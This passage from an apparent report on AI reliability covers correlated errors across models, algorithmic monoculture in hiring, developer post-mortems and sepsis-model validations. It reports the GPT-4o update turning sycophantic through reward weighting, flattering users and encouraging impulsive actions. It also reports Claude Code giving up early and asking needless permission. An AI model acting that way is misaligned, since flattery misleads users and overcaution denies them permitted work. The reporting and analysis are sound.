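The researchers expected models with more shared components to have more overlapping failures. To test this for shared training data, they used the same records to train models for different tasks, such as predicting from US census data whether someone has a job and whether they have health insurance. They compared these with similar models trained on separate samples from the same source. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same individuals more often, although both sets of models had almost identical average error rates. There were exceptions, and the overlap was much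 weaker when the researchers compared racial groups instead of individuals, so an audit by racial group could miss people whom every model fails.

The results were mixed for shared foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. The researchers trained image models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, building some on CLIP, a foundation model for images and text, and training others from scratch. The models trained from scratch overlapped most in their failures, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that these models all learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training protected against this. In the language experiments, failures overlapped most when the researchers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a final layer, as they had predicted.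 Shared data therefore seems to affect how much models' failures overlap, but the number of components the models share is a poor guide to the amount of overlap.

Toups and colleagues examined commercial systems that customers were already using. For each of three tasks, they compared three systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, on eleven test datasets in total. The expected figures below are the products of the three error rates:

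| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | Expected share failed by all three | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Sentiment in text (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Spoken commands (AMNIST) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% |

In all eleven datasets, the systems failed on the same cases more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Often, both of the other systems also failed on about half of the cases that the most accurate one got wrong, so a customer who switched providers after a mistake would frequently get the same mistake again.

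Updates to the systems did little for the cases that all three got wrong. When one system improved between 2020 and 2022, on average only 10% of the errors it fixed were in these cases, although they made up 27% of its earlier errors. In one update, Amazon's text system fixed 78 of these cases and created 78 new ones.

Systems may fail on the same cases because those cases are hard. Toups and colleagues found more shared failures where human annotators disagreed about the right label, but the systems also failed together on some images that the annotators found clear. Difficulty alone would explain the results only if about a quarter of the cases were roughly three and a half times as hard as the average. Shared training data or designs could be another cause, but the companies disclose too little about their systems for outsiders to check.

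The same paper gives a reason not to assume that different people make errors on different cases. On 656 photographs of skin lesions with biopsy results, the successes and failures of two dermatologists overlapped more than those of two models. The models' shared failures exceeded the rate expected from independent errors by the most for patients with the darkest skin, at 8.2% above that rate, while the dermatologists' overlap did not vary significantly with skin tone. Two dermatologists and two models are very small samples.

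Different language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

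Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this overlap may be harmless, since one wrong answer can be more plausible than another and good models might favour it. But it still makes one model less useful for checking another. When Kim and colleagues had a model mark other models' answers, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it had made the same ones. An organisation that replaces a human checker with a second model may lose much of the benefit of checking without noticing.

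The overlap between models' errors also depends on whether the models can abstain. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. When the models could abstain, their wrong answers matched less often than the paper's chance rate of one third. When they had to choose, the strongest models' wrong answers matched more than 75% of the time, compared with one half by chance. An employer that forces a choice between two similar candidates may therefore make its errors more similar to other employers' errors.

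Kim and colleagues had 20 language models score real résumés against real job descriptions to estimate how shared errors could affect job seekers. In their simulation, every firm advertises the same job and interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not every exclusion was a mistake.

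Evidence from actual hiring is much rarer. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) follows applicants whom several employers assessed with models from one vendor, pymetrics. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, even when the positions used different pymetrics models. Ten independent decisions would produce the same figure if each position rejected about 72% of applicants, so the 4% alone does not establish a problem. But the outcomes also differed systematically from what independence would predict, which is more telling. Since the data record rejections and not mistakes, some of the overlap may come from applicants who were weak candidates for every position.

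### Whether exclusion by a shared model is wrong

Suppose a shared model does keep some people out of many jobs for no good reason. An employer could reply that it is free to choose badly, and that a hundred employers making the same bad choice are no more guilty than one. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, accept much of this but reject the conclusion. By an arbitrary decision they mean one that fails to serve even the decision-maker's own aims, such as interviewing only people with purple shoelaces. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

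1. Every method of selecting people is imperfect and may include arbitrary criteria, so it will turn away some qualified people.
2. An isolated arbitrary rejection does not normally wrong the applicant.
3. When one algorithm, or several built on the same data, replaces many human decision-makers, its arbitrary criteria can keep the same people out of much of a sector.
4. Exclusion from a wide range of important opportunities is a serious harm that needs a justification.
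5. Arbitrary criteria serve no purpose, so they cannot provide one.
6. Arbitrary exclusion on this scale is therefore morally wrong.

Creel and Hellman defend the claim about isolated rejections against the objection that it is too generous to employers. Lenders in the United States must explain why they refuse a loan, but Creel and Hellman argue that this doesn't show applicants have a right to sensible decisions. The explanations have other uses, such as helping to expose racial discrimination and letting someone correct a false record of bankruptcy. Creel and Hellman make exceptions for fields such as criminal justice, where people have other rights that rule out arbitrary treatment.

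The argument does not depend on discrimination against a group, because a model could select the same proportion of men and women and still reject the same individuals everywhere. Creel and Hellman therefore want to make decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness, rather than make each decision less arbitrary. As evidence that uniformity is a realistic worry, they note that over a third of Fortune 100 companies used the same screening provider, HireVue.

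*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), whose second author also co-wrote the paper on the two competing firms, disputes the claim that more people are excluded when employers share criteria. Its main objection is that the number of jobs does not depend on how employers rank applicants. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs and every job gets filled, ten people remain unemployed under any system. Even if both firms rank applicants identically, the candidate ranked second may be the next firm's first choice, because the first firm has already hired the top candidate.

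In one example, three candidates compete for two jobs. A shared algorithm can rank the candidates in six ways, and a given candidate ends up jobless in two of them. Two separate algorithms can produce 36 pairs of rankings, and the same candidate ends up jobless in 12. The chance is one in three in both cases, so using separate algorithms can change who misses out without changing how many do.

This also limits what we can conclude from the ten-employer arithmetic. It counts rejections, but if employers fill all their vacancies, every wrong rejection makes room for someone else. Kim and colleagues added this constraint to their simulation, with 60 applicants and 30 jobs. Successful applicants got the best matches with the firms they preferred when all the firms shared a single model. Applicants the model rated highly had several offers to choose from. However, the firms hired fewer of the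 best applicants than when they used different language models.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a wider spread of chances is always fairer, though one could object that monoculture removes people's chances because a fixed ranking decides the outcome in advance. Suppose two candidates' merits would justify chances of 90% and 10% of getting a job. Giving the job to the stronger candidate outright makes their chances 100% and 0%, which is closer to those figures than the 50% each would get from a coin toss.

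Another objection is that a shared model might leave the same people unemployed year after year, but firms that use different models can do this too. Suppose two firms each hire one person, and one ranks three candidates A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A. They hire A and C and leave B without a job. If both firms reverse their rankings the following year, they hire the same two people again. If they instead shared a model that ranked the candidates A, B, C one year and C, B, A the next, C would miss out the first year but get a job the second. A shared model that kept relying on an unchanging and irrelevant trait would still exclude the same people each year, and Hedden and Raghavan answer mainly that a decent algorithm would not do so.

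The reply about fixed numbers works only where places are limited and someone fills them. Hedden and Raghavan think lending and college admissions are roughly like this, and they accept that a fixed score threshold would change the result. The benefits office uses a threshold. When it wrongly suspends a claimant, it does not pay someone else instead, so more wrongful suspensions leave more people without money. The claimant also cannot try a different office. If several agencies bought the same fraud model, someone it misjudged could lose housing support and unemployment benefit together, and no other claimant would gain. The exclusion argument is stronger here than in hiring, its usual example. But the office also has a duty to decide claims correctly, so even one arbitrary suspension may wrong the claimant.

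### The informational case for variety

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared model wastes information. Independent evaluators notice different things, so many of them together can identify good candidates more reliably than one can. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that each had their own estimates hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate.

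Variety can also prevent a good option from disappearing after an unlucky start. Suppose recruiters try a new kind of candidate, the first few happen to do badly, and a shared platform stops recommending anyone like them. The platform then collects no evidence that could correct the mistake. If this happens one time in ten, five recruiters with separate records would all make the mistake only one time in 100,000. Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for a simple choice between two options. If everyone always picks what looks best so far, a group with one shared record is more likely to miss the better option in the long run than a group with several separate records.

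Firms cannot all hire the same person, so most must go further down the list, which forces some experimentation. Even so, varied rankings did better than an ordinary shared ranking in a simulation of 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring.

Hedden and Raghavan give several reasons why the advantage may be smaller in practice. Human evaluators share biases, and separate algorithms often learn from the same data, so their errors are far from independent. A firm can also profit by finding good candidates whom the shared model overlooks, which gives it a reason to look for new information. They generalise an earlier result to show that when firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the total value of their hires is at least half the best possible. Many online platforms also deliberately show users some less promising results to learn more about those results.

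A single model could do better than many separate decision-makers if it combined all their estimates. In the simulation with 1,000 candidates, a shared ranking based on the average of every firm's estimate produced the best hires. But an office that replaced its caseworkers with a model would need to keep asking them for their estimates, which might defeat the purpose of building the model, as Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge in the case of hiring managers.

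## What developers' own post-mortems show

When a software service fails, its engineers often write a post-mortem, which describes the failure, its cause and how they fixed it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, have published several about changes that passed their tests and then made their products worse. Amazon has released only a short statement about failures of its shopping site in March 2026, and press reports based on internal documents conflict with parts of it.

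### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had aimed to make the default personality feel more intuitive and effective. Instead the model became sycophantic, or excessively eager to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The design intent is unusually clear here because OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy.

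OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how training produced this behaviour. OpenAI trains the model with several weighted reward signals, which may measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct or safe. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

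Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. In this invented example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer wins once user ratings have more than a third of the weight. Two changes that each shift 20% of the weight to user ratings would therefore look harmless separately but cause the problem together. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and reported that each of these had looked beneficial on its own. It gave no actual weights and called its explanation an early assessment.

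OpenAI then ran automated evaluations of the combined model's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations concentrated on harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, a small share of users received the new version and seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The A/B test was also a weak check for sycophancy because its measures included the same kind of user ratings that the update had added to training.

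Experienced OpenAI staff talk to each new model before release, and some said that this one's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more worried about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers and later called this the wrong decision. A New York Times investigation, excerpted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, describes a sharper conflict. Based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, it reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, but others overruled it when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) criticised OpenAI for letting automated evaluations and A/B tests override its human testers, which he considered the biggest mistake.

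OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring usage and feedback. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Detection took only about three days, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so many people could have received bad advice in that time, and OpenAI did not estimate how many did.

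The behaviour may also have started earlier. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times article republished in The Star, describes puzzling emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. If those conversations reflected the same tendency, the delay was at least several weeks, and restoring the previous version would not have removed it completely. OpenAI's post-mortem does not mention the emails.

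OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behavioural problems even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also planned trials with volunteers before some releases.

A later, mostly harmless case shows that developers can find a fault long before they find its cause. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's investigation into why its models kept mentioning goblins. After users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. It connected the rise to a training reward only months later, after releasing GPT-5.4. The reward was meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, but it favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

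The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. During training, mentions also rose in responses without that personality, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop, because it reused some of the model's outputs as training examples. It had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so it had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the mentions.

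### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

A service can also get worse when nobody has retrained the model. In August and September 2025, three faults affected the software and machines that run Claude. Anthropic intends users to get answers of the same quality whichever type of hardware handles their request. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the following history:

| Fault | Start | Requests affected | Repair |
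|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix on 4 September, complete by 18 September |
| Stray characters and errors in answers | 25 August | No figure given | Reversal on 2 September |
| The likeliest next word sometimes disappeared | 25 or 26 August (the account gives both) | No figure given | Reversals on 4 and 12 September |

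The first fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer texts, which made the answers worse. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread work across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the affected period had at least one message misrouted. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%.

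The second fault was a configuration error on servers using Google's TPU chips. It sometimes caused the model to assign a high probability to words or characters that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might get Thai characters in the answer, and a programmer might get code with an obvious syntax error.

The third fault arose from an attempted repair. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picks among the most likely. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU version occasionally dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. They later found that parts of the calculation used different levels of numerical precision and could give different results for which token was most probable. In August 2025 they corrected this and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been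 hiding an error in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, and the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results. This resembles the problem Sculley and colleagues described, in which improving one component makes another fail. Whether the error appeared also depended on unrelated conditions, such as whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect them to that day's change in routing. The first fix came 30 days after the misrouting began.

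Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, spot checks by engineers and an initial release to a small group. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A rare fault is also hard to see in an average. Suppose a benchmark sends 1,000 tasks through the live service, and the model normally solves 80% of them but only 40% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the expected score falls by 0.3 percentage points, which is well below the standard error from chance of about 1.3 points. If 16% are misrouted, it falls by 6.4 points, which is easy to see. Anthropic said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems and had developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones.

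Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not examine many of the failed conversations they needed to reproduce the faults. The company asked users to keep reporting bad answers and planned to develop better tools for investigating those reports without sacrificing privacy.

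### Three changes to Claude Code

Seven months later, Anthropic published another post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which press coverage dates to 23 April 2026. The company traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the product built around its models. Programmers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected.

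On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which determines how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. It wanted to prevent long waits that made the program seem frozen. Internal tests had found slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic judged the loss acceptable. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried making the setting more visible, but most people stayed on the default. It restored the higher setting on 7 April.

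On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change to make it cheaper and faster to resume a session that had been idle for an hour. The change was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less of a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The bug also stopped the system from reusing earlier computations, which Anthropic believes is why some users exhausted their allowances unusually quickly.

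The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews, automated tests and trial use by staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and it fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after the release. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not find it. This was a single test on code already known to be faulty, so it is weak evidence of how many bugs such a reviewer would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

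In the last change, on 16 April, Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and, unless a task needed more detail, no more than 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations with individual lines of the instructions removed, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

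Outsiders documented a decline in Claude Code's quality before Anthropic explained it. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, analysed more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions. According to TechRadar, she found that Claude's attempts to give up early, avoid responsibility or ask for unnecessary permission rose from none in early March to about ten a day. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, the symptoms she described, such as editing code before studying it, closely match the causes Anthropic found. But Laurenzo dated the decline from around February, before the first of the three changes, and her evidence comes from one company's use of the tool. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that one change she suspected only hid the model's reasoning. He may have been right about that change, since the post-mortem does not list it as a cause.

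Users were angry about how long Anthropic took to accept that there was a problem. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, wrote that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some customers suspected it was saving scarce computing power. Anthropic replied that the faults had specific technical causes and that it never deliberately makes its models worse. Lower reasoning effort and shorter histories do save computation, but the post-mortem's technical account can't establish how much this influenced the decisions.

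It is also unclear how much worse Claude Code became. The 3% figure measures the effect of one instruction on one evaluation. Nolan cites a 47% fall in code quality measured by TrustedSec, a security company, but that figure combines defects, security problems and completed tasks, so it measures something different. Nolan also cites tests by Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced security flaws in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. That one-point difference is little evidence of a decline, and the tests compare models rather than versions of Claude Code.

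To prevent similar failures, Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the public version. It also promised to run broad evaluations for every change to the standing instructions and to release changes gradually when they might reduce quality. InfoQ mentions complaints that the post-mortem left unanswered. Some users objected that Claude Code hands tasks to a smaller model more often than they expect. One pointed out that a person working interactively can notice and correct a drop in quality, whereas an automated process may carry the error through several more tasks.

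### The dispute over Amazon's outages

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. On 5 March, customers could not check out, see prices or open their account pages for six hours. More than 22,000 people reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, according to Fortune (2026), and Amazon attributed the outage to a software code deployment. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in the outage, according to internal figures relayed in The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. An incident on 2 March, in which the checkout page showed wrong delivery times, reportedly lost it another 120,000 orders. The incidents raised the question of whether AI tools were making Amazon's software changes less reliable.

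The Financial Times saw a briefing note for an internal meeting about the outages. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected a large part of the business. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, along with new uses of generative AI that did not yet have fully established safeguards. Roytburg adds that, according to the Financial Times, someone deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes from a document before the meeting.

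Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called this a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far, and said that the cause was unrelated to AI. That last claim is hard to accept as stated, because the incident as Amazon describes it depended on both the tool's wrong guidance and the engineer's failure to check it. However, an outdated wiki can also mislead engineers who aren't using AI.

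Amazon also denied responding with new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, contradicting the report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day programme covering 335 critical systems, in which engineers must get two reviews and document a change before deploying it. Amazon's denial would be consistent with this programme if its rules apply whether or not an engineer used AI.

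The dispute was the second in three weeks. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* dates Amazon's two public rebuttals to 20 February and 11 March. The first rebuttal responded to a report that AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at Amazon's cloud division. GeekWire reported that Amazon acknowledged one limited disruption in December and blamed it on an employee who had misconfigured access controls.

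Amazon also said that it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. It repeated this in March but gave no data, according to The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. Testing the claim would require comparing how often changes of similar difficulty cause incidents with and without AI assistance. The leaked notes suggest that some people at Amazon suspected a pattern, but don't establish that there was one. Amazon's statement omits the purpose of the changes, the tests they passed and the time it took to detect each fault, so the case can't be compared closely with the others.

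### What the tests measured and when people were overruled

The OpenAI and Anthropic cases differ in what the tests left out and in how people first noticed the problem:

| Change | Main evidence before release | What it left out | First known warning | Days from release to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Abilities, safety and user approval | Sycophancy | Staff testers, before release | About 5 |
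| Misrouted Claude requests | Benchmarks and spot checks | Faults in a small share of live requests | Users | 30 to first fix |
| Lower reasoning effort | Speed and quality of results | How much users would mind the loss | Users | 34 |
| Deleted reasoning | Code reviews, tests and staff use | Many turns after an idle hour | Users | 15 |
| Brevity instruction | A limited set of evaluations | A loss that broader evaluations detected | Anthropic's investigation | 4 |

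More testing of the same kind would have helped in only some of these cases. A broader set of evaluations exposed the harm from the brevity instruction. But a larger A/B test of GPT-4o would only have measured more precisely how much users liked the new version. OpenAI needed to test for a different quality, and its staff testers came closest to doing that. The company also paused internal use of a long-running model after failures that its pre-release evaluations had not captured, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

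The GPT-4o release is the clearest case in which a company had a relevant warning from people but gave more weight to measurements. The testers noticed something but had no power to stop the release. When Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort, users disagreed with the company about how much quality to give up for speed, and it initially discounted their judgement. Human reviewers examined the code that deleted Claude's reasoning and missed the bug. At Amazon, the engineer who followed the outdated advice could have rejected it. Post-mortems of single errors can't show how reliably developers catch faults in code. Measuring that requires controlled comparisons.

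### The limits of post-mortems as evidence

The companies chose which failures to publish and what to say about them. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it does not usually share so much technical detail, and both of its accounts followed weeks of public complaints. Failures that users noticed are therefore likely to be overrepresented. Companies also have reason to prefer some explanations, since admitting a technical mistake is less damaging than admitting a decision to save money at customers' expense. The New York Times interviews and the leaked Amazon documents added facts that the companies had omitted, but people who speak to journalists or leak documents also choose what to reveal.

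Post-mortems leave out failures that nobody noticed, which makes detection delays look shorter than they are. Suppose a company introduces ten faults, finds six after an average of 20 days and never finds the other four. Its post-mortems would show an average delay of 20 days, although the other four are still doing harm. The cases here also involve bad answers that users could recognise and complain about publicly, unlike the missed frauds in the benefits office.

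The post-mortems also cannot show how often human warnings should override good test results. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its account describes the testers' doubts about only one. Their warning would have been strong evidence against that release if it was the only one they doubted, but weak evidence if they had doubted all five and the other four had turned out well. A company could find out by recording its testers' judgements before every release and comparing them with what happened afterwards, including for releases that caused no trouble.

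## What independent measurements of deployed models found

Outside researchers can report failures that a developer would prefer not to publish, but they need records of what a model predicted and what happened afterwards. Hospitals keep both, and the systems below are all medical. Most of the studies cover one or a few hospital systems, so they can show whether a model worked there but not how common failure is across all deployments.

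### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors find hard to recognise early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes so that staff can start treatment sooner. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the scores from Epic's model with the outcomes of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

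The AUC doesn't depend on the score at which the software alerts staff. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the study's figures imply the following:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| Stays without sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| All stays | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of those alerts were right. Alerts could have most helped the patients who did not get antibiotics on time. The model caught just 183 of these patients, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

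The cause was largely Epic's choice of proxy for sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis. Billing practices differ between hospitals. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

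Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it could not reduce missed cases, and the AUC would stay at 0.63.

The original model also used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders them, the score can rise, and the model appears to predict what the doctor already suspects. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults in which the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers included scores from the whole hospital stay. The 2021 study excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened, which helps explain its much lower figure.

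The Epic sepsis model also had problems at hospitals other than Michigan's. *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse in places with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested it in two county emergency departments, where it caught 14.7% of cases with a median warning time of zero minutes. TechTarget describes a review of 22 outside evaluations of Epic's prediction tools, in which the sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65. The review covered only 34 sites for all of the tools together.

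### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model, which uses a different type of model and can be retrained by hospitals on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it over 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had adapted it to their own patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported.

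Comparing these figures with the 0.63 from 2021 would exaggerate the improvement, because the patients differed. On the same visits, the old version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. The new version still did better at every site and threshold.

Unlike the original version, it also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only warnings that came before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering antibiotics or a blood culture. Its AUC on this test was 0.80 to 0.90.

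Most alerts are still false. At a threshold that catches 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the model flags have sepsis, depending on the site. The score needed to catch that share was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or flood its staff with alerts. The study also had to exclude 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because they began within an hour of arrival, before the blood count the model needs for a reliable score was available. If these count as missed, the share caught falls from 60% to about 42%, though no model would have had much time to warn about them.

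A live model can also influence its own evaluation. The study counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order them, and a doubtful prediction would then count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

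Two other evaluations avoided the problem by running the model without showing its scores to staff. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a copy of the model on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, which had trained it on their own records from early 2023. Its performance showed no decline between March and August 2024. This is good evidence of stability, but it covers less than six months, before anyone acted on the scores.

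The AUC at Mass General Brigham was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. It also depended on which patients they counted. In about 68% of the visits, the emergency department sent the patient home. Few of these patients had sepsis, and they are relatively easy to rank below someone who is seriously ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 on the definition that gave 0.89 overall. Doctors choosing which of their admitted patients to examine first would get less help from the model than the overall AUC suggests.

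In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual way of calculating the AUC. The sepsis model they studied produces a score every 15 minutes, and most studies reduce these to one score per stay. At first, they used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. On 31,951 stays at the Tufts hospitals near Boston, this gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one.

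This method discards any false alerts that a sepsis patient triggered earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis also tend to leave sooner, after a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so they have less time to trigger a false alert. When the researchers checked every hour whether recent scores correctly predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

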